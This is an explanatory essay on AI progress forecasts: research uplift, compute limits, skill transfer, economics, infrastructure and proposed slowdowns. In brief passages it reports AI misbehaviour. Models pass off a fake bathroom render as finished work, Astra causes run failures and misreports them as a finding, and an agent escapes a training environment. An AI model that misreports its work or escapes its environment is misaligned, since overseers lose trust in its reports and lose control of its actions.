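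Some evidence suggests that even the value figures are too high. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, when METR's first experiment was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people. METR's own staff, who knew about that experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

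Anthropic staff reported a much higher uplift, 12-fold, in informal Slack polls that they answered with emoji reactions. METR treats this figure as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the danger, because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

The amount of code written is a more objective sign. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, but his colleagues at METR disagree. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the productivity gain is smaller.

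### Does a sevenfold uplift make sense?

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines what it means for AI to multiply productivity. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its present AI or to have technical staff who had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. The speed-up has to cover meetings and thinking as well as typing. By that definition, Greenblatt thought the fourfold uplift Anthropic had reported in spring was very unlikely.

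Tadepalli applies a similar test to the larger figures. In his first analysis of METR's report, he used a sevenfold uplift to explain an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. He later calculated that, in Greenblatt's formula, seven times the labour gives 7^0.55, or about 2.9 times the pace. Anthropic would need nearly 11 times the compute to get the same gain from chips. So if the uplift were real, the company would sooner lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

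OpenAI asked its own staff what they would give up to use the company's newest models instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its people. He calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

This comparison probably understates the effect, because the alternative was GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, rather than no AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. Still, trade-offs like these are a better guide than emoji polls because they make people think about what they would lose. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers. Someone who says AI makes them 12 times as productive might hesitate to say it makes them 1,100% more productive.

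### The compute-bottleneck objection

Tadepalli's main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train finished models, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. If experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, Greenblatt's model would give an overall speed-up of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute almost certainly did grow faster than its trend, because a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive.

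In his follow-up on 28 November, he estimated that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. On a rough calculation, if labour and experiment compute both rose above trend by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain in the formula. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, so the pace would be 1 + 0.44 × 0.9, or about 1.4, instead of 1.7.

There are two good replies to this argument. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for how much the company added. And if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused part of the gain from compute too. But the difference between gains from AI and gains from compute still matters for forecasting, because a company can run another thousand copies of a model far more easily than it can keep doubling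 its supply of chips. A speed-up that needs more chips as well as more copies will be harder to sustain.

Davidson draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same report. Some economists have argued that faster growth in research labour can't do much unless compute also grows faster. He thinks a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out this strong view. But his argument assumes that only labour accelerated, which Tadepalli disputes. If experiment compute also rose sharply, the speed-up doesn't rule out the strong view.

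Another of Davidson's arguments rests on the same assumption. He says that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think some link in the loop is stronger than before, because if AI didn't add much labour, research effort must be producing more progress than expected. But more compute would speed up progress even if every link were as weak as sceptics had supposed.

Even Davidson thinks a loop without extra compute could stall. He has always thought chips would most plausibly become the limit later, after AI has done much more of the work, and the report can't test that. Some new algorithms may also work only at very large scale, so finding them might require ever larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against both worries, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

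Overall, Davidson moved strongly towards earlier dates for automated AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He is unsure whether one would follow, and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project is. He says full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if the gains never compounded.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models have caught up with the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people, including him, had stopped considering it a serious rival. If better internal AI now determined which company led, a company with weaker internal AI shouldn't have been able to close the gap. This evidence is suggestive at most, because DeepMind may still be well behind on unreleased models, as he acknowledges, and reproducing an advance is usually easier than making it first. His point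 that METR's findings concern only AI research, not other work, is stronger.

### Measurements that could settle it

Anthropic could resolve much of the argument about compute by disclosing how much compute it has used for experiments each month since 2024. If that amount stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation fails, and an AI contribution of around 1.7 becomes much more credible. If it doubled relative to trend, AI's contribution was probably closer to 1.4. The company may regard the figures as a trade secret, but METR or another auditor could confirm which case applies without publishing them.

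A second assessment in autumn 2027 would show whether the speed-up compounds. A speed-up of 4x or more would be hard to explain without a strong feedback loop or a surge in compute. A fall towards 1x would suggest that chip supply or the difficulty of finding new ideas had become the limit. A steady 2x would be harder to interpret because, as Cotra points out, the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at double speed. A small change would be weak evidence, because the current interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. METR could narrow it by getting the same access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

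Better experiments on people are possible too. METR has suggested shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks that developers can't hold back, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. For surveys, it recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers instead of the workers themselves. It has also proposed asking workers what they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. An AI company could run a similar test with each new internal model by giving it to half of its research teams a month before the others and comparing what the two halves discover.

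## Whether skill in code and mathematics extends to other work

Faster AI research will produce AI that outperforms experts at everything only if AI's skill in code and mathematics carries over to work that software can't check. AI improves fastest at tasks with answers that software can check, and most of the evidence that AI will surpass humans soon comes from such tasks. Most paid work lacks such answers. A client decides whether a design is good, a business strategy may take a year to fail, and an electrician's work is physical.

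### Why checkable tasks are easier to train on

AI companies teach models to code and do mathematics largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. The program scores code by running tests, and mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by checking the proof with software such as Lean. This scoring is cheap and consistent, so a company can repeat it millions of times. Scoring a legal memo requires either a human expert, which is slow and expensive, or a second AI, which may make mistakes that the model learns to exploit.

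AI judges are still quite unreliable. The Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes one built for the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects. The judge opens the files in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the work. Its builders tuned it on older models until its approval rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so the humans rejected at least 65% of the work it approved.

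In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured. Training on the verdicts of a judge that saw only the picture would reward this kind of fake. The Remote Labor Index judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, and reinforcement learning depends mainly on knowing which attempts are better than others. But ranking two attempts by the same model is probably harder than ranking a strong model above a weak one.

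People who expect skills to transfer think general ability matters most. Planning a long job, noticing a mistake and trying another approach are useful to a lawyer as well as a programmer, and a model that learns these skills on code can use them elsewhere. Others think the main constraint is a lack of feedback, because software can't check a client meeting the way a compiler checks code. Tadepalli calls this the "fuzzy-task bottleneck".

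### What AI has achieved in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which would keep the count of prime numbers close to its expected value. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Just over three months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude had a complete proof.

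In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he was combining two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and guided the work to a real setting that resembled it. He says Claude then made dozens of contributions that left him in awe. The proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who settled a related problem using multiplicity, the number of times a root of an equation repeats. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X steps in the chain for a sum of length X.

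Alpöge works for Anthropic, and this division of credit comes from his own account. If it's accurate, the human chose the direction and the AI then did much of the hardest work. Claude did more than routine calculation, because it had to guess the right length for the chain before Lean could confirm that the argument worked. Research in every science involves making good guesses of this kind.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that the reviewers confirmed that the formal statement matched the informal one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that it didn't exploit a bug in Lean. They did this within a day, without having to understand the argument. Five days after the announcement there was also a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude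 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed. Almost no other profession can check such a large piece of work so quickly.

OpenAI's results in October needed much less human guidance. Its unreleased model wrote 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. It is less clear how much OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations owed to other people's ideas. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the problem after learning of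 a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations about the proof's origins.

### Tests on ordinary work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, April 2026, revised July), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the broadest test of everyday tasks. The study tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from a US government list of what each occupation involves. Experienced workers scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time and did better than an average worker 27% of the time.

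The models had no advantage on computing and mathematical tasks. They passed 55.6% of these, compared with 64.9% of tasks from doctors, nurses and similar workers, and 49.8% of legal tasks. The computing tasks were longer on average, but this explains only a little of the difference because length had a weak effect throughout. This is good evidence that AI's competence extends beyond work that can be scored automatically. But the researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt and limited answers to 700 words, so the models didn't have to find out what a colleague wanted or keep a project going for weeks.

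Mertens and colleagues call the pattern a "rising tide" because AI improved at short and long tasks together. A tenfold increase in task length reduced the success rate by 6.6 percentage points from a base of 60%. The slope they calculate from METR's software tasks is much steeper and implies a drop of 26 points for the same increase. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, it will reach 88 to 97% on most of the study's tasks by 2030, though the researchers consider this a fast scenario.

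They also estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 2.7 months, but this figure is not directly comparable with METR's 131 days. In their data, success barely falls as tasks get longer, so a small improvement adds a lot of length. On METR's tasks, where success falls more steeply, the same improvement would double the length only about every 11 months. Measured by the odds of success, AI therefore improved around 2.5 times as fast on METR's software tasks as on ordinary text tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but a gap that large supports the view that checkable work has a real advantage.

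AI does much worse on complete projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When MIT FutureTech announced its study in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), AI was still failing more than 95% of freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 has since completed 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not have scores yet.

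Part of that gain came from a better set-up. The budget rose from $30 per project at launch to $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI now criticises the work until the first one fixes it. The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer, so forecasters can't use METR's time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do this work. The test leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients, physical labour or results that take a long time to judge, and those projects may be harder still.

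Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was studying. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for employees.

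Results from commercial firms vary greatly with the choice of tasks. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores 75.5% on multi-hour jobs in banking, law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% on tasks chosen to be hard in eleven valuable fields. Companies may also tune their models to public tests. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% and Fable 5 scores 78.6%, but on Mercor's extended set of tasks they score 62.9% and 65.3%. Harder tasks would lower both scores, but they don't so easily explain why the models' ranking reverses.

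In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### More code but little more finished software

Even in programming, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more code. The number of completed tasks and projects showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a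 larger share of the code needed revision.

Economists at MIT and Wharton found a similar pattern among 100,000 developers, according to 虎嗅网's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The economists estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's code and the human work that follows it, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard economic formula, that elasticity gives:

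output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. If human work stays at 1, even unlimited code raises output to only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Much of the remaining work, such as reviewing and testing, involves judging whether the software does what people want, so progress in software also depends on whether AI's skills transfer to tasks that are hard to check. Both studies mostly cover tools older than today's best models.

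### Wrong answers and physical work

When an AI guesses at answers it doesn't know, it causes fewer problems in mathematics, where a checker rejects the bad guesses, than in a law office. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often models guess on questions they can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of those questions. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed at that rate on the rest would be wrong on about 12% of all questions. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), the firm gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These large differences suggest that companies can train models to guess less, although a model that declines to answer still hasn't completed the task.

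Robot control is a harder test of transfer, because a robot must handle objects and forces that text describes badly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models also hold the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. These results are some of the best evidence that general ability carries over to unfamiliar work, and they count against LeCun's view that language models are a dead end for physical tasks.

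Playground, which sells robot evaluations, reports that the best system's relative ability grew more than ninefold in three months. Relative ability here means the odds of beating an older system called π0, which rose from about 11:1 to 104:1. That raises the chance of winning only from 92% to 99%. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret, and it rose from 25% to 43% on five benchmarks. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

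### The economic record

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

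AI has had little visible effect on productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. These gains come from building and investing in AI, so they are almost no evidence of how useful it is. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

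Studies of young workers disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians also lost ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak labour market may explain part of the fall. Chen and Stratton ruled out a drop of more than 2.9% in total employment at firms that adopted coding agents, but for engineers alone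 they could rule out only a drop of more than 13.8%.

These weak figures are consistent with both sides' views because firms adopt AI long after it becomes capable. According to Todd, workers did 5.7% of their tasks with AI at the end of 2025. If AI saved them 30% of the time on those tasks, the total saving would be 1.7% of working time, spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared. That gain would be too small to detect reliably in national productivity figures, even if AI were already as good as its most enthusiastic users think.

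The effects could also arrive suddenly. A report that meets 65% of an employer's requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest, so the employer saves little until AI gets almost everything right. Hong and colleagues saw this happen with basic charts, which Epoch has partly automated now that Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time. Forecasters who give early dates expect firms to hand over many other tasks in this way within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to take decades.

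### Figures that would separate the views by 2028

The doubts about ability and the doubts about adoption predict different things, so no single statistic can settle both. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose about sevenfold in less than a year. At sevenfold a year, the best score would reach about 57% a year after Fable 5's result and 90% after two years. These are rough values that each view would lead us to expect by the end of 2028:

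| Figure | Latest | Skills transfer and firms adopt quickly | Skills transfer but firms adopt slowly | Skills don't transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects completed to a client's standard | 15.8% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Under 50% |
| Extra finished software at firms that adopt coding agents | At most 12% | Nearly as much as the extra code | Still far less than the extra code | Still far less than the extra code |
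| Annual US productivity growth | 2.1% | 4% or more | 2 to 3% | About 2% |
| Employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs | 19% | Much wider, with older workers affected too | Slightly wider | Little changed |

The freelance score should provide evidence first, because testers can publish it soon after a new model comes out. It would be more useful if they also ran the older models with the new budget and the second AI, since part of the rise so far came from changes to the set-up. Productivity figures for the whole of 2028 won't be available until 2029, and one strong year could reflect a recovery or a boom in investment. A high freelance score with weak productivity growth would mean Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the economy, even if the AI Futures Project was right about AI's abilities.

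## Whether chips, electricity, money or deliberate limits will slow progress

Most of the early dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project made this condition explicit in August 2026, after its forecasters realised they had never agreed on whether their dates allowed for government intervention. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. The same condition applies to the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, which gives a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Someone who saw a one-in-four chance of a deliberate slowdown would have to lower that to about 26 to 49%.

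The project's model already includes a forecast of how fast computing power will grow, which could be too high if factories can't make enough chips, power companies can't supply the data centres, or investors stop paying for chips and data centres.

### Chips, electricity and data

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

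Growth since then has been slightly faster than the rate Epoch tested. These are the yearly rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which it updated in November:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Computing power per dollar spent on chips | 1.49× |

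Training compute can't grow twice as fast as chip sales indefinitely. Over four years it would rise 625-fold while chip sales rose 39-fold, so the largest training run would need a share of the world's new chips about 16 times as large, unless companies also trained for longer.

AI companies can increase their share of the world's AI chips for a few years because they still use a minority of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stall in 2029, since the stock of chips would keep growing and the chips would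 keep improving.

The bottleneck in chip production has moved since 2024. An AI chip combines processors with stacks of fast memory, joined by a process called advanced packaging. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the global supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12% of advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory and packaging would require new production lines. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Output is still rising quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

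Electricity demand is growing almost as fast. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The power needed to train a leading model was doubling every year as of 2025. At that rate, if training a leading model took one gigawatt in late 2026, it would take 16 in late 2030. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. When they made that forecast, all the AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts.

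A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the data centres that will train models in 2027 and most of 2028 already exist or are under construction. A power shortage would therefore come too late to affect forecasts for 2027, and anyone watching construction would see signs of a 2029 shortage in advance.

Training data may run short sooner. Under a standard rule for using compute efficiently, a model's size and the amount of text it trains on should grow in equal proportion, so 625 times as much compute requires 25 times as much text. If a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, which LeCun says is almost all the public text on the internet, its successor would need 625 trillion. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that there is plausibly too little text even for the compute available in 2026, and very likely too little for the compute available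 in 2028 to 2030.

Companies that run short of text can reuse what they have, generate more with AI, or put the extra compute into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best in software and mathematics, so a shortage of text should delay AI progress less in AI research than in fields such as law or management.

### Who could pay for it

Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Together, these plans total about $740 billion. Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that the industry's largest companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July.

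They have promised to spend far more. In late October, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments at these four companies and Oracle, according to IT之家. The total consists of $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, up from $902 billion three months earlier. The earlier figure also comes from Bloomberg, as reported in *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

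The total is a poor guide to how many chips the companies will buy before 2030. Almost half of Meta's $800 billion is for data-centre leases that haven't started yet and run for up to 30 years, and the total also includes unrelated items such as content licences. But the contracts make a sudden halt in 2027 less likely, because the companies would still owe much of the money.

The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier. The company expects it to be positive again by 2028 and wants suppliers and customers to finance part of its early costs.

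A simple projection shows roughly how long this can last. Epoch found that the largest cloud companies were increasing capital spending by about 70% a year. The table starts from $740 billion in 2026 and assumes that each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year. It compares spending with a US economy of about $33 trillion, the size implied by Epoch's estimate that $1 trillion is 3% of GDP.

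| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Compared with US GDP today | Yearly growth in new computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.74 trillion | 2% | 1.5× |
| 30% | $2.1 trillion | 6% | 1.9× |
| 70% | $6.2 trillion | 19% | 2.5× |
| 168% | $38 trillion | More than all of it | 4× |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because buildings and power stations don't get cheaper as fast as chips do. Even so, chip sales are now growing at the rate in the 70% row, and nobody could pay for the growth in the bottom row without an unprecedented economic boom. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but AI companies can't sustain that rate once they use most of the world's chips.

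The leading supercomputer alone would be much easier to afford. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* relayed an Epoch projection from April 2025 that the top AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts, and cost $200 billion. That is less than Amazon's capital budget for 2026. So one rich company could probably build the largest training system of 2030 even if the wider boom had ended, although it would also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

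Customers would have to pay for the 70% path. If companies write off their equipment over five years, their purchases from 2026 to 2030 would cost them about $2.8 trillion a year by 2030, before electricity and staff. That is 28 times the $100 billion in combined yearly revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in July. Their revenue would have to quadruple every year for almost two and a half years to reach that level, which is about as fast as it has grown recently. But AI would have to do a large share of the world's paid work to bring in that much, so investors can recover their money only if something like the early forecasts comes true.

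If investors lose faith, AI progress could suffer less than share prices. The comment on scaling laws suggests that a burst bubble might leave AI companies in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would have under optimistic projections. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a loss that large would equal about one year of growth at that pace. If the stock only doubled each year after a crash, the loss would equal about 19 months of growth.

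### Local opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

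These votes will probably have little effect on AI before 2029. A project that a town rejected in November would have taken about two years to build, and the company can look for another town, state or country. The results matter more as a sign of what state and national politicians might do. Companies would find it much harder to avoid a moratorium in a few states with plentiful power than 40 separate refusals.

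### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

Some of the strongest calls to slow down now come from AI companies. The Rundown AI reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that labs couldn't safely keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" because their methods for aligning and monitoring models weren't good enough. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

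On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal can't slow progress until labs settle those points.

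Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on chips would not restrict.

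Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone is a bad basis for limits. Labs measure it before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything a model gains from that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, lists these examples, which use Anthropic's capability index:

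| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Under a limit set at a loss of 0.9, a lab could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5. Kaplan adds that labs could change the measured loss by choosing a different training set-up or test format. He also says a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

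OpenAI gained more than 15 points between GPT-4o and o1 without improving how well the model predicted text, so a lab that ran out of new text to train on could still make considerable progress.

### The AI Futures Project's pause

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for one, and perhaps the model itself.

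The longer-term version is the project's Plan A, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

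Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long such a pause could last before the leading country lost its lead. In his model, the leader is six months ahead, and about 81% of its rival's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances. If the leader pauses alone, the rival has less to absorb as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

A joint pause becomes harder to hold as time passes. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a country that cheats can advance faster in month 24 than in month 1. In Gan's example, the time the rival would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.9 months, deterring a breakout requires more monitoring than the agreement is worth to the countries. They reach that point after 18.9 months:

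| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan's illustrative inputs include compute doubling every six months, somewhat faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. Slower growth would give both countries more time, so a treaty that also limited chip production should last longer than one that only restricted training. Combining cheaper monitoring with shared safety research would also help. Even so, the example suggests that a five-year pause would be difficult to sustain through inspections alone.

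### Delays of months and delays of years

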